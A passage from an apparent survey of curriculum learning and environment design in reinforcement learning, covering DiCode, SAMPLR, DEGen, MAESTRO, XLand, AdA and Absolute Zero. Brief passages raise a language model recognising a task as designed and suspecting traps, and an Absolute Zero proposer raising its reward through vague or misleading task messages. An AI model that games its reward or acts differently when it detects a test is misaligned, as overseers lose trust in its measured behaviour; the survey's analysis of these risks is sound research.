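After two billion steps, DiCode's students averaged 48.55 on 1,024 new worlds, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative, ordinary training with no curriculum, over eight runs each. DiCode's students defeated gnome warriors, which live on a deeper floor, in 15% of episodes, while students trained by the other methods never did. Replay and SFL gave no advantage over ordinary training in this game. Both could choose only among random worlds, which differ in terrain but require the same skills in the same order. SFL also spent part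 of its step budget measuring solve rates.

The researchers then removed parts of DiCode, with five runs for each reduced version.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model has no information about the student or earlier levels | 41.12 |

Choosing the starting level by learnability accounts for about two of the seven points that DiCode gained. It mattered more for the hardest skills. Without it, success against gnome warriors fell to 0.6%. But most of the gain depended on letting the language model reshape the level and telling it how the student was doing.

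The average solve rate on the training levels stayed near 50% while the student improved at the ordinary game and the levels moved on to harder skills. Together, these results are good evidence that the curriculum followed the frontier. DiCode doesn't train the language model, so the model can't learn to raise its own score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* acknowledges that the method is still vulnerable to levels decided by chance. It suggests also tracking how fast the solve rate changes, because practice doesn't change the solve rate on those levels.

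### When the student is the problem

*Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether students remain able to learn from the levels these teachers choose. Its experiments use Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics tasks built from shapes, joints and thrusters, in small, medium and large versions. Most lasted two billion steps, with five runs per method.

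In the large tasks, replay kept prioritizing levels with low solve rates and low learnability. This is the reverse of the error in JaxNav, where mastered levels received high scores. Positive value loss depends on the student's predictions, and in the large tasks those predictions became much worse at ranking outcomes during training. The network's weights also grew, and its internal representations of different situations became more similar.

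Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed how the student learns but kept the teacher's rule the same. They limited the size of the weights in the part of the network that predicts returns, and had that part predict probabilities for a set of return ranges instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved results with replay, SFL, ACCEL and random levels. In a longer run on the small tasks, the ordinary student's return fell after two billion steps, while the modified student's was still rising at five billion.

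The modified students did better without always getting more learnable levels. Average learnability under replay stayed about the same in the small tasks, rose in the medium ones and fell late in training in the large ones. Some apparent failures of teachers may therefore be failures of the student's learning algorithm. The evidence covers only one family of tasks and one learning algorithm. Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the decline.

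### Where teachers find the frontier

A teacher can reliably find the learning frontier when each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, skill determines the result, and measuring solve rates is practical. It also needs a source of levels that the student can sometimes solve. JaxNav and the grid mazes meet these conditions, and DiCode comes close in Craftax because its levels have definite goals and their results depend mostly on skill.

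The case that teachers find the learning frontier is weaker for those that use the older regret scores, even though their students often beat those trained on random levels. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) still uses one of these scores, positive value loss, to rank levels, but only after an initial phase of random exploration. Liu and Chen argue that most levels have high regret early in training, so the ranking can't reliably identify the ones to discard.

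For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest replacing p(1 − p) with the variance of the student's returns on a level. Monette and colleagues had some success with a similar score, but variance also stays high when chance decides the outcome.

A student's solve rate can also change when the agents learning alongside it change. In the four-robot tests, SFL added up the learnability of each robot and sometimes chose maps where not all of them could reach their goals. A robot could gain from predicting where the others would drive, but the tests measured only how often robots reached their goals, so they can't show whether any robot learned to make such predictions.

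## The icy road: what a student learns about its teacher

The teacher in PAIRED was originally called the adversary, and it gets more reward when the student does badly. Just as a Go player learns about rivals, a student trained against this teacher learns how often hidden hazards turn up in its levels. That knowledge is often a handicap when the student is put to use, because the teacher no longer chooses the levels.

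### Is the teacher an opponent?

The argument for calling it one is theoretical. Dennis and colleagues treat the antagonist and the teacher as a single player in a zero-sum game against the student when they prove that PAIRED's student ends up with a minimax regret policy. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) describe the teacher as a co-player that makes all its moves at the start of the episode. They conclude that training one agent on a curriculum is "inherently a multi-agent problem".

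The case against the student learning about its teacher is that the two don't interact during an episode. The teacher finishes the level before the student takes its first step. The antagonist plays the same level separately, and its return doesn't depend on anything the student does. Knowing that the teacher often puts goals behind corners could help the student search more efficiently, but knowing only that goals are often behind corners would help just as much.

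Basing the student's reward on regret doesn't change this. Dennis and colleagues did so in some runs by deducting the antagonist's best return from the student's reward. They spread the deduction over the episode's steps, because taking it all at the end would have punished the student for reaching the goal. A fast student avoids part of the deduction, but the ordinary maze reward already favours speed. The two students never observe each other, so neither can tell whether its reward fell because it played worse or because the other played better.

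The zero-sum proof is also weak evidence that the student models its teacher, because an equilibrium strategy may not require any knowledge of the other player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. A minimax regret policy is similarly safe, since it limits regret on any level the teacher might choose. When levels are complete before the student moves, the case against modelling is stronger, because the student has a reason to fit the distribution of levels but no further reason to model the teacher that produced it.

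### Ice that the driver can't see

Tailoring the training distribution to the student can do harm. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains on roads with black ice, which is rare in reality and hard to spot in advance. A teacher designed to make the car master ice will include a lot of it, and the car may learn to drive very slowly even in fine weather.

Some invented payoffs make the problem concrete. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −20 on an icy one, while driving slowly always earns 5. If a share q of roads has ice and the student can't see which, then:

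expected return from driving fast = 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

| Share of roads with ice | Fast | Slow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (real roads) | 7 | 5 | Fast |
| 1/6 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.5 (the teacher's roads) | −5 | 5 | Slow |

The student trains on the teacher's roads and learns to drive slowly. On real roads it then earns 5 when it could have earned 7. More training with the same teacher won't help, because driving slowly is the right choice on the teacher's roads.

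This student has adapted to the teacher's habits without representing a teacher. It would have learned to drive the same way in a hard winter with ice on half the roads, and if the teacher were removed, it would keep driving slowly until it had retrained on enough dry roads.

A teacher that maximised exact regret would not keep half the roads icy. On an icy road, a fast student falls 25 points short of the best possible score, and a slow student loses nothing. On a dry road, a slow student falls 5 points short, and a fast one loses nothing. The teacher would therefore give a fast student icy roads and a slow student dry ones, so the student would keep switching between fast and slow driving.

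The cycle has one equilibrium, where the teacher puts ice on one road in six and the student drives fast one time in six. The student's expected regret is then about 4.2 on both kinds of road, the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve. But it earns an average of only about 5.3 on real roads, well short of 7. So even a perfect regret teacher, trained to equilibrium, can produce a driver that is too cautious for the roads it will use.

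### When the teacher's bias matters

The cautious driver is an example of curriculum-induced covariate shift, the mismatch between training and deployment mentioned in the background section. Jiang and colleagues show that this shift changes the best policy only when it affects settings the student can't infer from its observations so far, which they call aleatoric parameters.

Bayes' rule explains why. Let θ be the hidden setting and τ the student's history of observations and actions. Then:

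P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

The teacher changes only P(θ), how common each setting is. If the history is possible under just one setting, P(τ | θ) is zero for all the others, and it no longer matters how common that setting was. If several settings remain possible, the student weighs them by how often they occur under the teacher.

Suppose that frost is visible on 80% of icy roads and on 10% of dry ones.

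| What the student sees | Chance of ice on real roads | Chance of ice on the teacher's roads |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 47% | 89% |
| No frost | 2% | 18% |

When there is frost, the chance of ice is above one in six in both columns, so driving slowly is right and the teacher's bias does no harm. When there is no frost, the student should drive fast on real roads, but a student trained by the teacher drives slowly because the chance of ice in its training is 18%, just over the threshold. If frost were a perfect sign of ice, both columns would show 100% with frost and 0% without it, and the bias would never matter.

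All this assumes that the teacher produces every real-world setting at least some of the time. A student that never encountered ice in training may handle it badly even if it can see the ice clearly.

In mazes the problem is usually milder. The student can't see the goal at first, so where the teacher usually puts it may affect where the student looks, but the student can still find the goal by exploring.

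### Practising on ice without expecting it

The simplest remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to remove the teacher's control over the hidden settings. The teacher still chooses the shape of the road, but the program places the ice according to how often it occurs in reality. The student then has the right expectations, but it rarely meets ice and may never learn to drive on it.

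Their own method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose the ice and corrects what the student learns from it. It builds on Robust PLR, the form of replay that trains only on stored levels. In the driving experiment, each step on a replayed track works like this:

1. The program calculates how likely ice is on the rest of the track, given the real frequency of ice and what the car has met so far.
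2. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice ahead using those probabilities.
3. The student chooses an action, and the second simulator calculates the reward and the next state.
4. The student learns from this result, called a fictitious transition, and the episode continues on the original track.

In the example with invented payoffs, the teacher could still put ice on half the roads. But SAMPLR would calculate the reward for driving fast as if one road in ten had ice, so the student would earn 7 on average and learn to drive fast.

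This differs from naive grounding because the student's history still comes from the teacher's track. In the experiment, each track has its own ice rate, which averages one tile in 16 on real roads. After n tiles, of which k had ice, the expected rate for the rest of the track is (1 + k)/(16 + n). That is about 4% after ten dry tiles, but 19% if four of the ten had ice. The teacher's icy tracks produce the second kind of history far more often than real roads would, and SAMPLR then rewards the student as it would be rewarded on a real road with that history.

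Jiang and colleagues prove that this gives a stronger guarantee than training on real frequencies. A student trained on real frequencies could average within 1 point of the best possible return and still fall 100 points short on a kind of road that makes up 1% of the total. At equilibrium, SAMPLR's student comes that close to the best grounded policy on every level, including the rare ones. The best grounded policy is the best one for a driver who has realistic expectations but can't see the ice. Like the other equilibrium results, this one doesn't show that training reaches equilibrium.

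SAMPLR assumes that the simulator can reset to any exact state and that the designer knows how often each hidden setting occurs in reality. Many simulators can reset this way. The frequencies are known in games of chance, but elsewhere they may be estimates, and a biased estimate will produce a biased student. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment or estimating the frequencies from samples. They did neither in their driving experiment, because the program had a perfect second simulator and the exact formula for the ice.

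### What happened in the experiments

The simpler test has the student kick its way through locked doors in up to eight rooms and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right on each level, and the student can't tell which. The apple is right 70% of the time but gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is right. The average reward is 2.1 for always choosing the apple and 3.0 for always choosing the banana.

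After 200 million steps, students trained on random levels averaged about 1.0, and those trained with Robust PLR did worst of all. The replay curriculum kept swinging between levels where the apple was right and levels where the banana was, much like the teacher on the icy road. Naive grounding fixed the ratio at 70% and still let the number of rooms grow. Its students learned to take the banana whenever they reached the last room, and they solved more complicated layouts. (SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding in this game, because the hidden setting affects only the final reward.)

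The teacher's swings did less harm when the apple was right on 50% or 30% of levels than when it was right on 70%. The two fruits are equally good choices when the apple is right on 10/13 of levels, or about 77%, so at 70% a small bias is enough to change the best choice. At 30% the teacher has to distort the frequencies much more to change it.

The driving test used copies of Formula One tracks with invisible ice, where a car can neither accelerate nor brake. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

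| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR performed as well as naive grounding in realistic conditions and better on icier tracks, with statistically significant gains at 40%, 60% and 80% ice. Its students had trained on more ice but had not become too cautious for ordinary roads. However, a run took 42 hours instead of 24.

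Robust PLR did badly because its curriculum contained less ice than random levels did, which is the opposite of the problem in the story of the cautious car. Jiang and colleagues think this is because returns are higher on dry tracks, which leaves more room for regret. The comparison with naive grounding shows that selecting the ice through this curriculum was harmful, but the experiment never produced a driver that was slow because it had trained on too much ice.

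The result also doesn't show much inference by the student. SAMPLR's program keeps a count of icy tiles, but the student's network has no memory and works from the current image. The student more likely learned better car control than how to judge a track's iciness from the tiles it had already passed.

SAMPLR also shows how differently the two kinds of training treat knowledge of the other player. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a version of off-belief learning, a method for agents that have to cooperate with strangers. Agents trained together often develop private codes, in which an arbitrary move carries a message that only a training partner would understand. Off-belief learning prevents this by making each agent interpret its partners' past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, such as random play. Similarly, SAMPLR removes the teacher's influence on the student's beliefs by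 making the student interpret each level as if the real world had chosen the hidden settings. A Go player, by contrast, will still face rivals after training, so it would be a mistake to train it to ignore how they behave.

### Teachers that act during the episode

Anticipating the teacher could become useful again if the teacher acted while the student did. The teacher of PAIRED's hopping robot twists the robot's joints at every time step, but it follows a schedule based only on the time step, so it can't respond to a stumble. The robot's network has no memory, so it can't use earlier shoves to identify which schedule the teacher is following, but it can learn to stay upright under the forces that this teacher tends to apply.

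*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes a training method that gives the student more reason to learn about its opponent. In each episode, one adversary picked at random from a population disturbs the student throughout. A student with memory could benefit from working out early which adversary it faced. The method is meant, however, to stop the student from overfitting to any one adversary, so that it can withstand a wide range of disturbances.

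Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained victims against a population of opponents to defend against adversarial policies, the kind of attack that beat the simulated runner and KataGo. In two simple environments, a new attacker took longer to exploit these victims, and larger populations gave more protection. The victims may have learned to recognise types of opponent, or they may have settled on a style of play that was safe against most of them, and the attacker's training time doesn't show which.

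### A maze that appears as the student walks

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, by Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, describes a teacher that really can respond to the student. A student in a maze sees only a five-by-five patch, so their method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), can leave what lies outside the patch undecided until the student looks there.

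The episode begins with an empty plan and a random starting point. Whenever the student's view includes undecided squares, the teacher fills them one by one before the student can move. Each square becomes a wall, open floor, the goal or, in some versions, a key or a locked door. The teacher sees the student's current view, with the undecided squares marked, and its network has a memory of everything it has seen in the episode.

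The teacher can react to the student's path. If a student always tries the left-hand corridor first, the teacher can wait until it turns left and then put the goal somewhere else. The student has a memory too, and its moves now influence what the teacher builds. In principle, a student could learn that turning back early makes a goal more likely to appear, in which case it would be learning about the teacher's policy rather than about mazes.

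Mead and colleagues had other reasons for building the maze this way. A teacher that builds the whole maze before the student starts gets a single reward for dozens of choices, some of them in places the student never visits. DEGen divides the reward over the episode, so the reward for each choice depends on how valuable the student's next few steps are to the teacher. The student's randomness also makes the mazes more varied.

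### Scoring disappointment

DEGen needed a new estimate of regret because, with either of the two scores that replay normally uses, it did no better than random levels and usually did worse. One of these scores, positive value loss, rewards the teacher when the student does better than the student predicted, but a hard level is more likely to make the student do worse than predicted. The new score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), identifies moments when the student could have reached a good outcome but lost the chance.

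Suppose that the student predicts a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze. After a few steps the prediction rises to 0.8, and then a wrong turn brings it down to 0.3. If the predictions are right and the maze is deterministic, a return of at least 0.8 was possible from the start, because the student reached a position worth that much. It is now heading for 0.3, so the score is 0.5. For a stretch of n steps from time t, with V as the student's prediction and R(k) as the discounted reward collected over the first k steps, the formula is:

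score = max over k from 0 to n of [R(k) + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)] − [R(n) + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)]

The full method takes a weighted average over different values of n and then averages over the steps of the episode.

A student's predictions can be too optimistic, which would let a maze with no path to the goal get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. For a maze that exists for only one episode, this presumably means the teacher scores zero unless the student reaches the goal. Such a teacher does best when the student makes a mistake and then recovers, so its objective is not simply the opposite of the student's.

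The students were tested on eight mazes designed by people, with eight training runs per method. In the harder version, the student had to find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. Only the training mazes grew larger from column to column.

| Method | Plain mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 13×13 | Key mazes, 17×17 | Key mazes, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEGen | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |
| Replay with MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
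| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| Sampling for learnability | 88% | 68% | – | – |
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – |
| Trained teacher that finishes the maze first, with MNA | 34% | 8% | – | – |

The new score accounts for much of the improvement in the key mazes. With the older scores, replay succeeded in only 3% of attempts using positive value loss and 29% using maximum Monte Carlo. Most random mazes can be solved without the key, and the older scores rarely selected the ones that required it.

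Building the maze during the episode also made a large difference (last row). A trained teacher that used the same score but could not observe the student did worse than random levels, even when it also started the student at a random point. DEGen's lead over replay was negligible in 17 by 17 mazes but large in 21 by 21 mazes, where random generation rarely produces a maze in which the key matters.

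The results are less one-sided in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo solved 51% of attempts, DEGen 49%, and ACCEL with the new score 21%. DEGen is also slower to train. A run in the plain mazes took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for replay and 6 for ACCEL. Mead and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of student updates, not equal computing time, and they accept that replay may be the better choice in small mazes.

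None of these tests shows whether the students learned to anticipate their teacher's behavior. All the test mazes were fixed in advance, so a trick that worked on a responsive teacher would have been useless or harmful there. The good results suggest that students didn't depend heavily on such tricks, but they may still have learned some. Pairing a trained student with a DEGen teacher from a different run could test this. If the student did much worse with the new teacher, on mazes that were no harder for other students, it had probably learned patterns in its own teacher's behavior.

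### Recognising a task as designed

A language model could plausibly go further and represent a designer. Its training text contains exams, riddles and trick questions, and people's reasoning about what the people who set them intended. It might therefore suspect a trap in an odd-looking task without learning the idea from reward. The maze, driving and robot experiments can't show whether language models do this in training, because the students in them learned only from their own levels.

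A good test would change the apparent purpose of a task but keep its content the same. Experimenters could give a model identical problems, sometimes telling it that a program drew them at random and sometimes that a teacher chose them to make it fail. Only a student that represented a designer would have a reason to look harder for a trap in the second case. The experimenters would also have to check whether the model's answers improved, since it might repeat the suspicion in its instructions without using it to solve the problem.

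## MAESTRO and XLand: when the task contains other players

A student that will have to race or fight others needs opponents to practice against, and changing the walls or ice in a level can't provide them. An opponent's strength depends on the level, and the level's difficulty depends in turn on the opponent. This is a problem for the obvious approach of running two curricula side by side, with prioritized level replay choosing the levels and self-play supplying the opponents.

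### Why two separate curricula miss the worst case

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan et al., 2023) extends unsupervised environment design to games with several players. Its formal model keeps the free parameters Θ and gives each player its own observations and rewards. With one player, it is the same as the underspecified POMDP from the background section. *MAESTRO* defines regret for each pairing of a level with a co-player (any other agent in the level). Regret is the best return any policy could get on that level against that co-player, minus the student's return.

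Samvelyan and colleagues point out that an empty arena may be hardest when the opponent attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest when the opponent is defensive. The table below gives invented regrets for a student in such a game.

| Opponent | Open arena | Maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Ambusher | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | |

A teacher that considers only opponents picks the ambusher, which has the higher average regret. A teacher that considers only levels picks the open arena. Combining these choices puts the ambusher in an arena where it cannot hide, and the student's regret is 0.3. The student's real weakness is against the charger in the open arena, where its regret is 0.6, but neither teacher finds that pairing.

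The same thing happened with trained agents. In each of two games, Samvelyan and colleagues estimated one student's regret at the end of training on 16 random levels against each of a set of opponents. In both games, combining the level with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret did not produce the pair with the highest regret.

### How MAESTRO chooses a pair

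MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning) keeps a population of frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. Each copy has its own buffer of up to 1,000 levels. Training works like this:

1. Find the highest estimated regret in any buffer and choose the past copy that the buffer belongs to. Every other copy keeps a small chance of selection.
2. Half the time, replay a level from that copy's buffer. The student plays the copy there and learns from the game.
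3. Otherwise, generate a random level and let the student play the copy on it without learning. Store the level in that copy's buffer if the estimated regret is high enough.
4. From time to time, freeze the current student and add it to the population with an empty buffer.

With ten past copies and the setting Samvelyan and colleagues used, the chosen copy would play 91% of the games and each of the others 1%.

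MAESTRO uses separate buffers because level replay works poorly with ordinary self-play. In self-play the opponent changes with every update, so a stored score soon describes an opponent that no longer exists. Using frozen copies as opponents avoids this, but scores still go out of date as the student changes, so MAESTRO also takes staleness into account, as ordinary replay does.

If there is only one level, MAESTRO becomes a version of prioritized fictitious self-play that ranks past opponents by regret instead of by the student's chance of winning. The two rankings can differ, because an unbeatable opponent is the hardest one available, but the student's exact regret against it is zero.

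### What the equilibrium result covers

Samvelyan and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, the student and its opponents at equilibrium play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent knows the whole level in advance and the student doesn't. Each does as well as it can against the other given what it knows. The levels come from a distribution that maximises regret. If both players can see everything, the student plays a Nash equilibrium on every level the teacher uses.

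As with PAIRED and replay, nothing shows that training converges, and Samvelyan and colleagues list this as an open question. The proof also has a weak step. It treats an opponent chosen for high regret as a best response to the student, but that opponent may not be the one that does the student the most harm. Suppose one opponent beats every possible student, and another is beatable but the current student only draws with it. A regret teacher picks the second, even though the first does more harm.

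The result therefore seems to need the further assumption that each opponent has become as strong as it can be against the student on its levels. Samvelyan and colleagues assume this on the grounds that the opponents evolve alongside the student. But MAESTRO's opponents are old copies of the student with frozen weights.

### Laser tag and racing

The experiments used two games. In the first, two players move around a grid with walls, and each sees only the five-by-five patch in front of it. The first to hit the other with a laser gains a point and the other loses one. In the second, two cars share a track, and the first car to reach each tile earns twice as much for it as the second. The cars can push and block each other. (Both cars can earn points from the same tile, so the racing game isn't zero-sum and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.)

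Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six other methods, each of which combined one way of choosing opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritized fictitious self-play) with either random levels or replay. They trained ten students per method for laser tag and five for racing, then held a tournament on 13 laser tag levels designed by people and 21 Formula 1 tracks. No student had trained on any of these levels or tracks.

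MAESTRO's students had the highest average returns in both tournaments. In laser tag, the self-play methods led early because they updated their students more often, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In racing, MAESTRO beat each of the six competitors, and its cars spent less time on the grass. Replay also did better than random levels in racing, so choosing levels helped even without matching them to opponents.

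Two comparisons suggest that the choice of opponent mattered too. Versions of MAESTRO that picked past copies at random, or by the student's chance of winning, learned more slowly and ended up weaker. On four laser tag levels and three tracks, MAESTRO's students also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates. The specialists knew the level perfectly, so they probably lost because they had met too narrow a range of play.

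The laser tag levels gained more walls throughout training, while their grids grew at first and then shrank once stronger opponents had joined the population. In a small arena full of walls, the student still has to find its way around, but it meets its opponent sooner and more often. The replay methods also favoured dense walls but didn't shrink the grids as much. This is good evidence that the opponents affected which levels were worth practising on.

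The tournament is a weaker test than the one KataGo failed, because none of the opponents had trained specifically to beat MAESTRO's students. MAESTRO scores its pairs with positive value loss in racing and maximum Monte Carlo in laser tag. Rutherford and colleagues later found that these scores are often high for levels the student has already mastered, so MAESTRO might improve with a better score.

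The racing network has no memory and receives only the last four frames, so it can react to the other car but can't accumulate information about how that car tends to drive. The laser tag network has memory and faced varied opponents, so training gave it some incentive to identify which kind of player it was facing, but the tournament results can't show whether it learned to do so.

Samvelyan's doctoral thesis describes a successor called MADRID, which looks for weaknesses in a trained player instead of training a new one. MADRID keeps an archive of football situations, sorted by the position of the ball and by the reference policy used to estimate regret. It makes small changes to a situation and keeps the ones that increase the player's regret. Samvelyan ran it on TiZero, an existing football agent, and one of the weaknesses it found involved the offside rule.

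### XLand: filtering games by difficulty

DeepMind had already trained agents on a much larger mixture of levels and players in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). Each task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each player knows only its own goal and earns a point for every time step on which that goal is met, up to 900 points.

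The test games all had two or three players, and the training games came from a similar generator. At first the other players stood still or moved at random. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and the best agent of each generation joined the pool of co-players for the next.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful, so a filter tested each one first. The student and a policy that acted at random each played the task ten times. The task entered training only if it passed three checks:

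- The student rarely got a high score.
- The student usually did better than the random policy.
- The random policy got a low score.

For example, one possible setting rejects a task if the student ever scores more than 450 points on it or ever fails to beat the random policy by 2. The right thresholds change during training, so Stooke and colleagues trained several agents in parallel with different thresholds. When one agent did better than another across the whole range of tasks, they replaced the weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of the stronger one.

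Training without the filter lowered the agent's 10th-percentile score, which reflects performance on tasks where it was weak, by about 65%. Training without automatic tuning of the thresholds lowered it by about 20%. The filter did not use information about who the other players were, but from the third generation onwards the tasks that passed it had stronger co-players and more competitive games. Presumably, as the agents improved, tasks with weak co-players were no longer hard enough to pass the filter.

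The final agent scored at least one point on every test task that a human could solve, though this is a low bar. It also played hide-and-seek and capture the flag reasonably well, neither of which it had trained on.

Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the agent during the last generation and played every pair against each other at hide-and-seek in 1,000 worlds. Later copies were better at both hiding and seeking, and the two skills improved in turns, as in an arms race. But the copies had never trained against one another, only with players from earlier generations. Stooke and colleagues think the skills came from other games, including some in which the agent had to keep another player in sight while that player pursued its own goal.

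So the improvement didn't require a rival that adapted during training, though it may well have required other players, since a moving player is hard to replace with a wall or a sphere.

XLand also includes a small experiment with no other players. To produce varied worlds, Stooke and colleagues trained an agent whose only goal was to get near a particular object. They started with one open room and repeatedly made random changes to existing worlds. They added a new world to the training set only if the agent succeeded at least once in 100 attempts but in fewer than half of them. The worlds came to include long routes, forks, narrow paths and hidden objects. The method worked for navigation, and it is close to selecting levels by solve rate, a version of which Rutherford and colleagues proposed three years later.

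### AdA: a curriculum for one player

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, tested single-player training on a far larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a new version of XLand with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. The task can hide some of these rules, so the student has to discover them by experiment.

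The student gets up to six trials at each training task. The world resets and the student's network weights stay the same between trials, but the student keeps its memory, so it can use what it found out earlier. In one test task, AdA tried different pairs of objects, ran into dead ends and eventually found the right pair. In later trials it went for that pair more directly.

The main agent trained alone on a pool of 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The researchers compared three ways of choosing from the pool:

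| Method | How it chooses tasks |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Every task is equally likely |
| Filtering | Tests each task much as XLand's filter did, but compares the student with a policy that does nothing instead of one that acts at random |
| Replay | Keeps the tasks with the highest estimated regret on the last trial |

Filtering and replay both did much better than uniform sampling, on the first attempt at a new task and after several. Replay did best, especially when the student had many trials. Replay's score uses only the last trial, so it favours tasks that the student still finds difficult after a chance to adapt. Under both methods, the tasks became more complex as training went on, for instance by having more rules to work out. The researchers ran each method only once, which they justified by the small differences between runs of AdA.

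With more trials, the agent improved on over 80% of new tasks drawn from the same distribution. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players did. Comparing their absolute scores is less fair because the humans reported lag.

A second agent trained on a mixture of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. Its partners were past versions of itself, selected by replay as in MAESTRO. On almost 90% of new tasks, this agent improved with more trials. Two copies learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall. On tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random.

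That comparison shows that two competent players do better than one, which is useful but unsurprising. It is weaker evidence that the agent can infer what a partner will do, because each copy's partner had exactly the same habits. A better test would pair the agent with a competent but unfamiliar player.

These systems belong to an earlier period of research. AdA's largest network had 533 million parameters, and its researchers believed it was the largest yet trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. XLand-Minigrid later let researchers run similar games with much less compute, and choosing tasks by learnability worked better there than replay. Others stopped training from scratch and started with language models, which can write tasks as well as solve them.

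### Which skills need other players

AdA is the strongest case so far for environment teachers. The agent trained without a rival on tasks that kept getting harder, and choosing tasks near the frontier of its ability clearly beat choosing them at random. It also learned to test its surroundings, infer something hidden during an episode and act on the inference, which is a large part of reading another player.

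A hidden rule stays the same while the student investigates it, but another player can change its plans, respond to the student or try to mislead it. A student that trains alone is never rewarded for handling this, so the training tasks have to include other agents if the goal is skill against them. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The methods MAESTRO was compared with all trained against opponents, so the experiments don't measure how much worse a student would do if it trained alone.

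Training with other players isn't always enough either. In one of XLand's test tasks, the other player follows the agent around, and the agent earns points by leading it onto a red floor. The agent never managed this, even though it had trained on games with other players. It couldn't see the other player's goal, so it would have had to move about and watch how the other player responded. Stooke and colleagues say the agent didn't try this, and they attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind.

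After about 30 minutes of extra training on this task, the agent could reliably lead the follower to the floor. It could have done this without learning to predict how other players behave, because the follower always behaved the same way and one routine was enough. Training it with a mix of players that follow it, flee from it or ignore it would give it a reason to find out which kind it had met.

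## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: language models that set their own tasks

AdA's billions of training tasks all came from one simulated world with a few kinds of object and rule. A language model can write a task as a program or a paragraph of text, which allows far more variety but makes the tasks harder to check. A program can test whether a maze has a route to the goal, but a maths question may have no answer, or its writer may have got the answer wrong. Two systems from 2025 address this problem, Absolute Zero by running code to get the answer and R-Zero by taking a vote.

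Both use the same basic loop:

1. The proposer, a language model with a prompt that asks for tasks, writes a task.
2. A check throws out unusable tasks.
3. The solver, also a language model, attempts the task several times.
4. The solver earns reward for each answer that matches the accepted one, and the proposer earns reward according to how the attempts turned out.
5. Reinforcement learning updates adjust both roles.

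### Absolute Zero: tasks that a computer can mark

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one model for both roles and change only the prompt. Each task consists of a Python program, an input and the resulting output. There are three types of task, and each hides a different part.

| Type | Proposer writes | Solver sees | Solver has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The program and the input | The output |
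| Abduction | A program and an input | The program and the output | An input that gives this output |
| Induction | More inputs for an existing program, and a message about it | Half of the input-output pairs and the message | A program that also works on the other half |

For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item of the result, turning [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. In the deduction task, the solver has to predict [2, 1]. In the abduction task, it is given [2, 1] and can answer with any three-item list that starts with 1, 2, because the check runs the solver's answer through the program and compares the output with [2, 1].

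A Python executor also checks the proposer's work. The program has to run without an error, return something, use no packages from a list of risky ones, and give the same output on two runs. That output then serves as the correct answer, so no one has to label the tasks. Every task that passes has at least one solution, the one the proposer started from, which rules out the equivalent of a sealed maze. The repeated run also removes most programs that depend on chance, which would otherwise behave like the coin-flip levels that distort regret scores.

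Nothing checks the message in an induction task. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver usually fails, so a vague or misleading message could raise it, as long as the solver still succeeds occasionally.

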